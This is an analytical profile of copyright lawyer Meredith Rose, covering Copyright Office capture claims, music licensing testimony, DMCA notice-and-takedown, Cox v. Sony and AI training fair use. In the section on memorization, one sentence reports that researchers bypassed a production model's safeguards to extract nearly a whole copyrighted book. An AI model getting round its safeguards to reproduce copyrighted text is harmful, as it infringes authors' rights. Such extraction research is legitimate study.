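# The career of Meredith Rose, copyright lawyer at Public Knowledge

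## Education, earlier posts and the job at Public Knowledge

Meredith Rose, also known as Meredith Filak Rose, is a copyright lawyer and senior policy counsel at Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group in Washington, DC. Rose joined the group in 2015 and became known there for work on music licensing and the liability of internet platforms. Generative AI later drew copyright lawyers into AI policy. Companies train their models on vast amounts of text, images and music, much of it under copyright, and people can use those models to imitate a living singer's voice. Whether either requires permission is largely a question for Rose's field.

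Rose has a bachelor's degree (A.B.) and a law degree (J.D.) from the University of Chicago. According to her Public Knowledge staff biography, *Meredith Filak Rose*, she previously worked in consumer policy at three organizations: the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone, broadcast and internet networks; the Trans-Atlantic Consumer Dialogue, a forum in which American and European consumer groups agree on joint recommendations to their governments; and Knowledge Ecology International, a nonprofit that works on intellectual property and access to knowledge, including medicines. Only the last has intellectual property at the center of its work. The biography has no dates for the degrees or jobs, so their order and length are unclear, and it doesn't include Rose's reasons for turning to copyright.

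Rose was a policy advocate at Public Knowledge in September 2016, when the group issued a press statement in Rose's name. SXSW's 2020 speaker biography, *Meredith Rose*, lists Rose as a policy counsel. Public Knowledge announced Rose's promotion to senior policy counsel in an undated notice, probably from 2020 or later. In it, the group's president, Chris Lewis, called Rose "one of the foremost experts on music licensing and copyright policy" and pointed to repeated invitations to testify before Congress. Such praise is common when employers announce promotions, but the invitations are a matter of public record. Rose still held the post in April 2026, according to Public Knowledge's staff list, *Our Team*.

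That list has only 18 names, for an organization that works on broadband access, net neutrality, radio spectrum, content moderation, platform regulation, free expression, copyright reform and AI. Broadband remains a large part of its work. Krishnan (2026), in *Public Knowledge Expands Broadband Team*, reported new broadband hires in October, during a push for cheaper service and stronger consumer protections. The ten-member board includes Brewster Kahle, the founder of the Internet Archive, a digital library that has been a party to major copyright litigation.

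A policy counsel at a group like Public Knowledge seldom represents individual clients. The job is to persuade officials by testifying at the invitation of congressional committees, sending comments to agencies that are planning a rule or a study, and filing amicus briefs, which offer judges arguments in cases between other parties. Reporters also ask for quotations, often for use the same day. According to GW Law's *Meredith Filak Rose*, Rose has pressed consumer positions before the FCC, the Federal Trade Commission, the Copyright Office and members of Congress, and through amicus briefs in the Supreme Court and several federal appeals courts. Comments and briefs are harder to attribute to one person than testimony, because they are usually filed under the organization's name and several lawyers may have worked on them.

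Rose's work has broadened over the years. The staff biography lists copyright, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA, the 1998 law that adapted copyright to the internet) and telecommunications regulation. By 2020, her SXSW biography also listed music licensing, competition and "fan creativity", meaning the stories, art and videos that fans base on books, films and games. She took on controlled digital lending when she was promoted. In this practice, a library scans a printed book it owns and lends the scan to one reader at a time while the paper copy stays on the shelf. A more recent profile from the Copyright Society, an association for people who work in copyright, lists artificial intelligence second, after copyright, and omits telecommunications.

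Rose still teaches in her earlier field. She is a professorial lecturer in law at George Washington University Law School and, according to the Copyright Society, an adjunct professor for the school's *Federal Communications Law Journal*.

### The legal terms

Copyright gives the author of an original work control over copying it, distributing it, performing it in public and adapting it. The right arises automatically once the author fixes the work in a tangible form, and government registration only records it, as Fagundes and Vishnubhakat (2024) point out in *Copyright's Administrative Law*. For most works that individual authors have created since 1978, US copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. The work then enters the public domain, and anyone may use it.

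Fair use is the American rule that permits some copying without a license. Judges weigh four factors that Congress wrote into the statute: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. The statute has no formula for combining them, so the outcome of a new kind of case, such as AI training, is hard to predict.

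A safe harbor is a conditional protection from liability. Under Section 512 of the DMCA, a platform that hosts its users' uploads does not owe damages for their infringements if it meets certain conditions. The best known is that it must promptly remove material when a copyright owner sends a valid complaint, a procedure lawyers call notice and takedown.

The right of publicity gives people legal control over the use, mainly commercial, of their name, image, voice or likeness, whereas copyright protects works. In the United States, the right of publicity comes from state law and varies by state. The proposed NO FAKES Act would add a federal right over computer-made imitations.

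### The Copyright Office and *Captured*

The US Copyright Office, a small agency that Congress established inside the Library of Congress in 1897, is involved in nearly every dispute over these rules. Its head, Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter, testified in May 2026 that it had about 450 full-time employees, significantly fewer than in 1976 (Perlmutter 2026). They register works, record transfers of ownership, and advise Congress, courts and other agencies. They also run certain statutory licenses, which are permissions with terms set by law, so users don't have to negotiate with each owner. Every three years, the office leads a review under Section 1201 of the DMCA, which bans breaking digital locks. The review determines who may lawfully break one, for example to repair a machine or test its security.

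In September 2016 Public Knowledge published *Captured: Systemic Bias at the U.S. Copyright Office*, a 50-page attack on the agency. Rose spoke for the report publicly. Intellectual Property Watch's *US Copyright Office Charged With Industry Bias* (2016) quoted Rose in the announcement calling the office "one of the starkest examples of a captured agency" in the federal government. It is less clear whether Rose wrote any of the report. Public Knowledge's summary names no authors and contains nearly the same sentence, so the wording may have been the group's as much as Rose's.

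Public Knowledge defined regulatory capture as an agency being repeatedly steered away from the public interest and toward the industry it regulates. It attributed bias at the Copyright Office to material and cultural ties with the entertainment business and to political incentives for the office's leaders. It also argued that officials came from rightsholders' companies and trade groups and later returned to them. Intellectual Property Watch reviewed the office's press releases and found that virtually every recent leader, lawyer or policy official had an industry background. Public Knowledge also accused the office of straying into subjects far from copyright, including farm equipment, vehicle emissions and aerospace safety.

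The most vivid episode has the weakest evidence. Record labels had sued Launch Media, an online music service, and much depended on whether the service counted as "interactive", since the law places many more restrictions on interactive services. The Copyright Office wrote in a memo footnote that Launch was probably non-interactive, then changed the footnote to the opposite. Techdirt's *The Copyright Office Acts As Hollywood's Lobbying Arm* reprinted the explanation from *Captured* that, according to a memorandum by Launch's lawyer, the official who drafted the footnote blamed the change on a phone call from the Recording Industry Association of America, the labels' trade group. The memorandum was evidence at trial, but it is only one side's account of what the official said about the call.

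The Vimeo case is much stronger because the criticism came from judges. The Copyright Office had concluded that the Section 512 safe harbor did not cover sound recordings made before 1972, which would have left platforms exposed to liability whenever a user uploaded one. The federal appeals court in New York rejected that reading as "a strained interpretation" at the very least, and found that it rested largely on a misreading of the statute.

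But an agency can misread a statute without being captured. The law professors Fagundes and Vishnubhakat describe an office with deep but narrow expertise to which Congress kept giving new duties without a settled idea of its purpose, sometimes because Congress saw it as a weak agency that it could influence. Their leading example is the Section 1201 review. Tractors run on software with digital locks, and Congress put copyright officials in charge of the exceptions for such locks. On that account, Congress caused some of the straying outside copyright that Public Knowledge blamed on the office. This does not explain why the office's errors so often favor rightsholders, if they do. *Captured* collects cases that an advocacy group chose to make its point, and a fair test would also need cases in which the office sided with users.

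In December 2016 the leaders of the House Judiciary Committee proposed better computer systems for the Copyright Office and more authority for the office to adapt its practices. Manne and Turkewitz (2016) defended the proposals and were less polite about Public Knowledge than some other critics. In *Public Knowledge's Lonely Echo Chamber of Copyright Advocacy*, they treated the group as isolated, as the title suggests.

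### The fight over who controls the office

The question of whom the Copyright Office answers to arose again in May 2025, in a dispute that had little to do with record labels. President Trump removed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, and named Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, to replace her. The administration then tried to fire Perlmutter, who sued on the grounds that Blanche was not validly appointed as librarian and had no power to remove an official of the legislative branch. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, let Perlmutter stay in office during the suit.

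On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court left that arrangement in place. CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now* (2026) called it a rare loss for the administration in its efforts to fire officials. The loss was narrow. The order was two sentences long, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026), and the justices noted in it that they were not ruling on the merits. A day earlier, in two other removal cases, they had held that presidents may fire members of agency boards despite laws requiring good cause, but that governors of the Federal Reserve must get at least some process first. The administration has since returned to the D.C. Circuit to argue that the Federal Reserve ruling, which protected Governor Lisa Cook for the time being, does not help Perlmutter, as Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief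 Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* reported.

Rose discussed the case on a Copyright Society panel about what would follow if the Supreme Court held that the Copyright Office belongs to the legislative branch. Such a ruling would matter beyond one official's job because the office makes rules and runs licensing schemes. American constitutional law normally treats that work as executive, so the ruling could invite challenges to those powers.

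On June 8, 2026, the House passed H.R. 6028, the Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act, by voice vote. Under the bill, the president would choose the Register of Copyrights and the Senate would confirm the choice. Accounts differ on where the bill would leave the Copyright Office. Bloomberg Government's *House Passes Bill to Move Copyright Office to Executive Branch* (2026) places it in the executive branch. Representative Joe Morelle, the senior Democrat on the House committee in charge, said in a floor speech that the amended text keeps it in the legislative branch (Committee on House Administration Democrats, *House Passes Legislative Branch Improvements Legislation*, 2026). Morelle is right about the formal position, but the Bloomberg Government headline is closer on practical control, since its reporters also described the bill as a step toward letting the president appoint and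 fire the register.

In March 2026, Public Knowledge had joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), library organizations and others in urging Congress not to fast-track the bill, according to an EFF article carried by Techdirt. This seems at odds with *Captured*, in which Public Knowledge complained that the Copyright Office was cut off from effective government accountability, since a register whom the president picks and the Senate confirms would be more accountable, at least to politicians. EFF, speaking only for itself, argued that copyright industries would spend even more on lobbying over the choice of register, and that the office would lose the supervision of a library whose mission is public access to knowledge. It also objected that the bill would move several powers directly to the register, including the final say over the Section 1201 exceptions, which now belongs to the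 librarian.

The Senate received the bill on June 9. LegiScan's *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act* showed no further action as of September 2026.

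## Music licensing and platform liability before Congress

On May 15, 2018, Rose testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on S. 2823, a package of three music bills. The largest, the Music Modernization Act, changed how streaming services license songs.

A recorded song usually involves two copyrights. One covers the musical work, meaning the notes and lyrics, and typically belongs to a songwriter or music publisher. The other covers the sound recording and usually belongs to a record label. A streaming service needs rights in both. It could use a statutory license, also called a compulsory license, for the musical work at a rate the government sets, but services had to obtain that license song by song and often couldn't find out who owned a song.

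The bill offered digital music services one blanket license for all musical works. It also created a database of who owns each work and a licensing collective to gather and pay out royalties. Rose (2018), in *Testimony of Meredith Rose*, supported all three. The database would cut the cost of finding owners, and the blanket license would make it easier for startups to compete. The collective would help songwriters who had no publisher to look after their interests.

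### The rate standard

Rose objected mainly to how this part of the package would set prices. The Copyright Royalty Judges, a panel of three at the Library of Congress, decide what a service pays under a compulsory license. For some licenses, § 801(b) of the Copyright Act required them to consider more than the market price, including the public's access to creative works and, in Rose's reading, the health of competition among music services. The bill replaced this with the "willing buyer, willing seller" standard, under which the judges estimate what the two sides would have agreed to in an open market.

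Rose saw a problem with the evidence for such an estimate. Judges would look to existing deals, which the biggest companies had made with each other. A newcomer would have to pay a price set in negotiations it had no part in, and one its established rivals could already afford. The first version of the bill changed the standard only for musical works. The version before the committee also changed it for recordings played on satellite radio and by some older subscription services, and Rose asked the Senate to keep § 801(b) for both.

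In response, Mitch Glazier, then president of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), pointed out that for recordings, § 801(b) itself favored incumbents. In *Responses of Mitch Glazier, President, RIAA to Senator Grassley's Questions* (2018), he wrote that only a few early services, such as SiriusXM and Music Choice, still paid under the old standard, while more than 3,000 others already paid under the willing buyer, willing seller standard. In the first satellite radio case, the judges found that a market rate would be 13% but set the rate at 6%, rising to 8%. Glazier put the cost to performers and labels at more than $1 billion over a decade.

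That estimate comes from an interested party, but even without it, keeping § 801(b) for recordings would have preserved a discount that newer competitors couldn't get. Rose's argument was stronger for musical works, where old and new services paid under the same standard. Congress adopted the "willing buyer, willing seller" standard for both recordings and musical works.

### Recordings from before 1972

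The second bill in the package, the CLASSICS Act, dealt with sound recordings made before February 15, 1972, which Congress had left to state law when it gave newer recordings federal copyright. In 1976 Congress allowed state protection to continue until 2047, and in 1998 it extended that to 2067. Some digital services concluded that they could play the older recordings without paying anyone, because the federal license didn't cover them and, in the services' view, state laws gave no right over digital performances. The CLASSICS Act would have created a federal right over digital performances of these recordings, lasting until 2067.

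Rose agreed that the older artists needed relief. The industry had cheated many of them, disproportionately artists of color, and Congress had then neglected them. But Rose objected to the length of the new right, and to adding it on top of state law instead of bringing the old recordings fully into the federal system.

The testimony used the 1924 song "If You'll Come Back" as an example. Its notes and lyrics would enter the public domain at the start of 2020, but the 1924 recording would stay under private control for 143 years, until 2067. Rose proposed ending protection 95 years after a recording was made. The recording would then enter the public domain or, as a fallback, return to state law.

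Congress settled on terms in between. Section 1401 of the copyright title of the US Code protects recordings published from 1923 through 1946 for 100 years, and those from 1947 through 1956 for 110. Later recordings keep the 2067 expiration date. The 1924 recording therefore entered the public domain on January 1, 2025. The table assumes that each recording came out in the year it was made.

| Year of recording | CLASSICS bill | Rose's proposed cap | Enacted law |
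|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 143 years, to 2067 | 95 years, to 2019 | 100 years, to 2024 |
| 1950 | 117 years, to 2067 | 95 years, to 2045 | 110 years, to 2060 |
| 1960 | 107 years, to 2067 | 95 years, to 2055 | 107 years, to 2067 |

Rose's side got most of what it wanted for the oldest recordings, but no concessions on the length of protection for 1960s rock and soul recordings, which are worth far more money.

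Glazier had opposed any cut, writing that the 2067 date was already law and that the bill did not extend it. He also disputed the 143-year figure, since a bill that took effect in 2019 would give only 48 years of federal protection. He was right, because the 143 years combine state and federal protection, though Rose's testimony described them all as federal.

But states could protect old recordings until 2067 at the latest, and California's statute ends protection in 2047. Rose gave the example of a California library that wants to stream Elvis Presley's early Sun Records sessions in July 2054, to mark the centenary of his first live performance. State law would allow it. Under the CLASSICS Act, the library could press and hand out copies of the recordings but couldn't stream them. For Californians, the bill did lengthen protection by two decades, and Glazier didn't address this in his answer.

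They also disagreed about preservation. Rose described early country, Hawaiian and theater music that survives only on brittle shellac discs, which labels had shown little interest in saving and archivists hesitated to copy because the law was unclear. Glazier replied that owners invest in old recordings when they can expect to earn from them, and that free services would reduce that investment. This is plausible for Elvis, but much less so for a yodeling record that no label has reissued since the 1920s. The enacted law includes an exception that lets people make noncommercial use of an old recording that nobody is selling, after a search and a public notice, if the owner doesn't object.

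Glazier's most serious argument was that owners had property rights until 2067, so ending them early would be a taking, for which the Constitution requires the government to pay. Congress shortened the term anyway. It is hard to tell how much Rose influenced that decision. Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, asked Glazier about Public Knowledge's concerns over the term in his first written question, so the objection had reached the people writing the bill. But 42 intellectual property professors had also written to the committee to criticize the CLASSICS Act.

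### Notice and takedown

Two years later, Rose returned to the Senate Judiciary Committee to testify about Section 512 before its intellectual property subcommittee. The hearing, *Is the DMCA's Notice-and-Takedown System Working in the 21st Century?*, took place on June 2, 2020. The other witnesses included Don Henley of the Eagles, the president of the Authors Guild, and a film composer.

The procedure starts when a copyright owner sends a platform a notice that identifies the work, the allegedly infringing material and where to find that material. The owner must also state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. The platform must promptly remove the material to keep its safe harbor, and it tells the user. A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, swearing to that belief under penalty of perjury and agreeing to answer a lawsuit in federal court. The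 platform forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and restores the material if the complainant doesn't sue.

No judge reviews the claim before the material comes down. Rose (2020) says in *Testimony of Meredith Rose* that this lets private parties censor one another online, and that the victim's only recourse is to file a counter-notice, wait 14 days and risk a frivolous suit. The statute sets the wait at 10 to 14 business days, which can be almost three weeks. For a news report or a political video, that delay may amount to permanent removal. Section 512(f) makes people liable for knowingly false notices, but Rose called it a dead letter in practice.

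Rose cited a study by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield to conclude that bad takedown notices are "pervasive". The researchers examined a set of more than 108 million takedown requests and classed about 30% as "potentially problematic" and 4.5 million, or about 4%, as fundamentally flawed. The two figures measure different things, and Rose's conclusion relies on the larger one. In 13.3% of requests, for instance, the researchers had difficulty identifying the material that the sender wanted removed, which makes the notice defective even though the infringement behind it may be real.

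Individual cases show people using copyright complaints for purposes other than protecting their work. When unreleased Starz shows leaked in 2019, the company sent takedown notices against tweets and articles that only reported the leak. Some people copy an unfavorable article to an obscure website, give the copy an earlier date, and then report the original as the infringement. Benzinga, a financial news site, had an article removed from search results this way. In 2016, an Amazon lawyer told the Copyright Office that more than half of the notices its Kindle publishing service received came from authors trying to lower their rivals' bestseller rankings.

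Some rightsholders wanted platforms to go further and filter uploads automatically, so that material would stay down once removed. Such a filter compares each upload with digital "fingerprints" of known works. Rose described how these filters fail. The database can list the wrong owner. A filter that requires a close match misses a song that someone has sped up slightly, and loosening it to catch more evasion also flags more innocent material. False matches are especially likely in classical music, since two pianists playing the same Beethoven sonata sound much alike and the sonata itself is in the public domain. YouTube's Content ID, often held up as the industry standard, once flagged a video of original white noise.

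Better software could fix some of this, but it could not easily resolve Rose's last objection, that a match shows only that a work is present, while fair use depends on why someone used it. For example, a critic's excerpt and a pirate's upload can contain the same thirty seconds of film.

Rightsholders, by contrast, complained that the system leaves them to police the internet. According to News Media Alliance's *Senate Committee Holds Hearing About Section 512’s Modern-Day Impact*, Henley testified that the system robs creators of their property. The Copyright Office had just finished a long study that found the balance "tilted askew" from what Congress intended. Rose acknowledged that policing their own work is difficult for artists, but faulted the office for dismissing users' concerns. The office had also concluded that a platform could lose its safe harbor by asking a complainant for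 more information. Rose took this to mean that platforms would have to honor even an obviously bogus notice.

Rose argued persuasively that faster removals and mandatory filters would hurt users. Her testimony offered much less to an independent composer who finds the same piece uploaded again every week. Its one firm demand, that Congress stop copyright owners from getting people's home internet cut off, addressed a different problem.

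### Broadband and *Cox v. Sony*

To qualify for the safe harbors, broadband companies as well as websites must have a policy of terminating the accounts of repeat infringers. Rose argued that this rule suited the internet of 1998 better than that of 2020. In 1998 most people went online through a service such as America Online (AOL), over a telephone line run by a different company. Someone who lost an AOL account could sign up with a competitor the same day, and the telephone kept working. By 2020 one company usually supplied both the connection and the line. More than 100 million Americans lived in homes with only one broadband provider, so an accusation against one teenager could leave a whole family without internet access.

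This argument reached the Supreme Court in a lawsuit against Cox Communications. Sony and other music companies sued Cox in 2018 for continuing to serve subscribers whose accounts they had repeatedly reported for illegal downloads. A jury awarded them $1 billion. Cox couldn't use the safe harbor because a court had already found that it lacked a reasonable policy for repeat infringers.

Public Knowledge filed a brief supporting Cox in September 2025, with Rose's colleague John Bergmayer as counsel of record and Rose also listed on the cover. In *Brief of Public Knowledge as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners*, Bergmayer and Rose (2025) repeated the history of dial-up and argued that the safe harbors are optional, and that a company that fails to qualify for one has not thereby infringed copyright. They wrote that the plaintiffs still had to show that the company was responsible for what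 its customers did, and that carrying customers' traffic is no more a contribution to piracy than supplying the electricity for their laptops. They also argued at length against vicarious liability, which depends on supervising an infringer and profiting directly from the infringement. That argument was irrelevant because the appeals court had already cleared Cox of vicarious liability and the Supreme Court had declined to review the issue.

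Rose was blunter in the press release, accusing the labels of being "addicted to the shakedown". Public Knowledge also used a broadband figure less precisely in the release, telling reporters that over a third of Americans have only one available provider. In the brief, that figure is for households with one provider or none at a particular speed.

The Court ruled for Cox on March 25, 2026, without dissent. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a company is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. Plaintiffs can prove that intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. The Court also agreed that the safe harbors are only a defense and create no liability, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright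 Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains.

The ruling went further than Bergmayer and Rose had asked. They had accepted that a company could be liable if it knew of specific infringements and materially contributed to them, a test that lower courts had used for years. The majority dropped that test. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the ruling was too broad. She wrote that internet providers no longer realistically face liability, so they have little reason to follow the DMCA's conditions.

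Rightsholders soon dropped their repeat-infringer suits against internet providers other than RCN, Van der Sar reported in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels’ ‘Last’ Piracy Liability Lawsuit*. RCN had asked a New Jersey court to dismiss its case, which it calls the last from the major labels.

Less has changed for platforms that host uploads. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' group, said the decision covers only internet providers that don't copy, distribute or host infringing material. The Congressional Research Service reads it more broadly, as making it harder to sue social networks, online marketplaces and AI companies over what their users do. Even on that reading, a platform can be liable for its own copying, or vicariously if it profits directly from infringement it could stop. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement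 Liability for Service Providers* therefore predicts that most providers will keep following the DMCA.

That does little to address Rose's 2020 complaints about wrongful takedowns. A platform faces somewhat less risk if it ignores a bad notice, but nothing requires it to ignore one. If platforms abandoned the DMCA, as Sotomayor feared internet providers would, their users could lose the counter-notice, which exists only under the DMCA.

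Congress may reopen the subject. At a House hearing on June 30, 2026, lawmakers and witnesses called for updating the DMCA, according to Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026). Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy* reported that members of both chambers have also introduced bills that would let courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites. Under these bills, broadband companies would again enforce copyright, but without disconnecting anyone.

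### *Streaming in the Dark*

In March 2023, between the Senate hearing and the Cox case, Rose wrote about the music business again in *Streaming in the Dark*, a paper on where listeners' money goes. Listeners spend more than $12 billion a year on music streaming, yet artists receive fractions of a penny per play.

Rose could not trace how streaming money is divided because the contracts that divide it are secret. On Public Knowledge's blog, Rose wrote that fewer than half a dozen people at each of the largest record companies are allowed to see the company's licensing deals with streaming services. Artists can't see the deals that determine their pay, and many aren't allowed to discuss their own contracts with each other. Rose had to work from a few known examples, mainly a leaked contract between Sony and Spotify, and infer the rest.

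Rose concluded from these that services compensate labels partly with favors. A label might get discounted advertising, good positions on playlists, or a recommendation algorithm that leans toward its catalog. The service saves cash, and the label gets something valuable that it doesn't have to share with its artists. This also matters to the 2018 argument over rates, because the "willing buyer, willing seller" standard requires judges to examine private deals. If those deals include such favors, their cash prices are a poor guide to what music is worth.

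The market is also concentrated, with the three major record companies collecting almost 85% of US digital music royalties, according to Public Knowledge's announcement of the paper. A service can hardly launch without all three catalogs, so each company has great bargaining power. Spotify's usual defense, on its *Loud & Clear* website, is that it pays about two-thirds of its music revenue to rightsholders. That explains where much of the $12 billion goes, but not how much of it the labels and publishers pass on, which Rose also asked about.

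Rose asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate because it can compel companies to hand over contracts that researchers never see. The paper also called for whistleblower protections so that musicians and industry staff could give the agency evidence under seal. This was its most sensible proposal, because people outside the industry know so little about it. However, Rose's rhetoric went well beyond the evidence. On the blog, Rose relied on a few contracts to describe music markets' slide into anticompetitive behavior as close to a law of nature.

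The paper also recommended changing how services divide subscription money. Typically, a service pools the money and pays rightsholders according to their share of all plays. Suppose two subscribers each pay $10. One plays a star's songs 90 times, and the other plays a local band's songs 10 times. The band has a tenth of the plays, so its share of the $20 is $2, before the service takes its cut. Under the "user-centric" model that Rose favored, each subscriber's money follows that subscriber's own listening, so the band's share is the full $10. The model doesn't change the total, and if the band has a label, its contract still determines how much of the $10 the musicians get.

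## AI training data and fair use

Five months after *Streaming in the Dark*, the Copyright Office asked the public how copyright law should treat generative AI. Rose and Nicholas Garcia, a policy counsel at Public Knowledge, filed a joint response on October 30, 2023. *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia and Rose, 2023) argued that existing law could handle most of the problems and that expanding copyright to restrain the technology would be a mistake.

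### From dataset to model

Garcia and Rose split the process into three stages because different parties often carry them out. In dataset creation, someone collects text, images or music, or only a list of links to them. In training, a developer runs this material through a model and adjusts the model's numerical weights until they capture patterns in the material. In deployment, a company connects the finished model to software that takes a user's request and returns an output.

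Copying is most obvious when someone builds a dataset. Garcia and Rose argued that this copying is generally fair use, relying on two earlier cases. In the first, Google had scanned more than 20 million books to make them searchable, but showed users only snippets. The federal appeals court in New York held in 2015 that this was fair use because the search tool gave information about the books without replacing them. In the second, *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade copied Sega's software to learn what a game needed to run on the Genesis console, then wrote its own games for it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed the copying even though the new games competed with Sega's.

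Neither case closely matches a model that writes fiction. Google copied expressive works to build a search engine. Accolade built competing products, but it copied to get at functional details that copyright doesn't protect. A company that trains on novels and sells a system that can write them copies expression and may also compete with it. According to the transcript of a Colorado conference where Rose also spoke, Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), Casey Fiesler, who studies fan communities and copyright, distinguished using text to create a search engine from using text to create more text.

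Garcia and Rose argued that training itself does not infringe copyright, so a court need not consider fair use. Copyright restricts copying, not reading, and they considered training "generally analogous to reading a book". If a court did apply the four fair use factors, they thought training would still qualify, because developers extract patterns from works rather than republish them.

But a computer, unlike a person, has to copy a book to read it. Garcia and Rose replied that the copies can be fleeting, as in any digital access, and that developers don't need to keep them. Bruni, in *Training on Trial*, objects that the comparison with human learning distracts from the copying involved in training. The first judges to rule on generative AI training agreed with Garcia and Rose only on their fallback argument, treating training as copying that needed a fair use defense.

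### What a model keeps

In the filing, Garcia and Rose disputed a claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion stores its training images in compressed form. Artists had made the claim in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, their lawsuit against the model's developer. Garcia and Rose answered that anyone can download the trained model as a 4 GB file, while the smallest version of its dataset holds around 80,000 GB of images. They wrote that no compression could fit the dataset into the model, so "the model does not contain its training data within it."

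The arithmetic supports only part of that conclusion, because it rules out storing every image but not storing some of them. The dataset has about two billion images, which leaves roughly two bytes of the 4 GB model for each, far too little to store a picture. But a model need not divide its capacity equally. At the dataset's average of 40 kilobytes per image, 4 GB could hold 100,000 images if the model held nothing else.

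There was already evidence that Stable Diffusion stored some of its training images. In January 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that they had recovered near-identical copies of about a hundred, after searching among the images that appeared most often in the dataset. Garcia and Rose wrote that an "ideal model" could not reliably reproduce its training material, which is true but is weak evidence of what actual models do.

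Later research on books found similar results. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that the largest models they tested had not memorized most books, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of the first Harry Potter novel and George Orwell's *1984*. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in some cases extracted nearly an entire book. Famous works that appear repeatedly across the internet are especially likely to be memorized.

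The legal consequences are less clear if a model has memorized a passage but never shows it to a user. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, Judge William Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the company's models retained compressed copies of books. He still found the training to be fair use, noting that the authors did not allege that any infringing copies had reached users. The Copyright Office, however, reasoned that copying a model's weights may itself infringe if the weights have memorized protected expression. That would matter most for companies that release models for download, since every download is another copy. In *Andersen*, the judge dismissed most of the artists' claims in the week Garcia and Rose filed, but let an amended version go forward in August 2024.

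### Opt-outs, disclosure and pay

Although Garcia and Rose denied that creators had a legal right to refuse training, they wanted AI companies to respect refusals. They proposed opt-outs using machine-readable flags like robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website that bots should not visit. The flags would cover only AI training, so that archives and search engines could keep working. They argued that requiring consent in advance was infeasible because training a model takes so many works. They also opposed making opt-outs a legal duty, which would give copyright owners more than the law now does.

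Experience with robots.txt is not encouraging. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (2026), by Rose's colleague Lisa Macpherson and Anna Tumadóttir of Creative Commons, which publishes free licenses for sharing work, cites an estimate that 30% of web scrapes violated explicit robots.txt instructions. The estimate comes from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots for access and so profits from their worry about scraping, but even a much lower figure would be a problem for a system that depends on voluntary compliance. Garcia and Rose suggested a separate enforcement system but did not explain how it could bind a company that never agreed to it.

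Garcia and Rose were stricter about disclosure. They argued that developers should publish their full training data, or a summary when the data is private or sensitive, so that outsiders can check it for bias, privacy violations and copyrighted works. They thought full publication would be easier for small developers than writing reports. That works when the dataset is a list of links, but publishing a folder of copyrighted novels would make the novels freely available. Garcia and Rose also rejected any duty to notify copyright owners, because identifying them in a huge dataset may be impossible.

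They also did not want a system in which developers must buy licenses. The filing refers readers to an answer to the office's Question 13 for the reasons, but contains no such answer.

Garcia and Rose looked outside copyright for ways to support creators' incomes. Artists and writers sell to a few large buyers that can hold down what they pay, and many creators are independent contractors who can't bargain collectively. Garcia and Rose wrote that copyright had never given most creators a living wage and that more copyright wouldn't either. They recommended competition policy, labor law and a stronger social safety net, and cited the contract limits on AI that Hollywood screenwriters had won by striking as an example.

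The strike also shows copyright helping workers. At the Colorado conference, the law professor Xiyin Tang described interviews with writers who had taken part. Tang said their main leverage was that US law gives no copyright in purely AI-generated work. Studios needed human writers on a script to own its copyright, so they readily agreed to credit and pay the writers.

Garcia and Rose accepted that copyright requires a human author and suggested that applicants document their process to show what they had contributed. They also thought a separate, weaker right for AI-assisted work was worth exploring, perhaps lasting five or ten years, with cheaper registration and limited damages. An illustrator who uses AI for part of an image might find that useful. But a studio could use it too, and the more protection it gets for AI-assisted scripts, the less it needs writers. Garcia and Rose wanted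 productivity gains to go mainly to creative workers, and a right open to everyone does little to ensure that.

### Harm to the market

The Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report on AI training on May 9, 2025. According to the Federalist Society's *AI Training vs. Copyright Law*, the office concluded that some training is fair use and some is not, and urged that licensing efforts continue. The Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, brought together Rose and Regan Smith, general counsel of the News Media Alliance, to discuss the report. The alliance represents publishers, many of whom want AI companies to pay for their articles. When the society announced the event, more than forty cases were pending in the United States, and a Delaware court had ruled against fair use in one.

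Two rulings from San Francisco followed in June. In *Bartz*, authors had sued Anthropic, which had bought and scanned some books and downloaded millions more from pirate sites. Alsup found that training and scanning the purchased books were fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the settlement's approval to July 2026.

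Alsup's division resembles the one Garcia and Rose made in 2023, when they wrote that how developers store training data should not affect the model's legal status. They did not discuss pirated books. Their defense of datasets made what proved to be an important assumption, that most of the material was already on the open web.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta had also used pirated books, but Chhabria did not treat that as decisive. He said Meta had won because these authors made the wrong arguments and presented too little evidence, and that other authors might do better.

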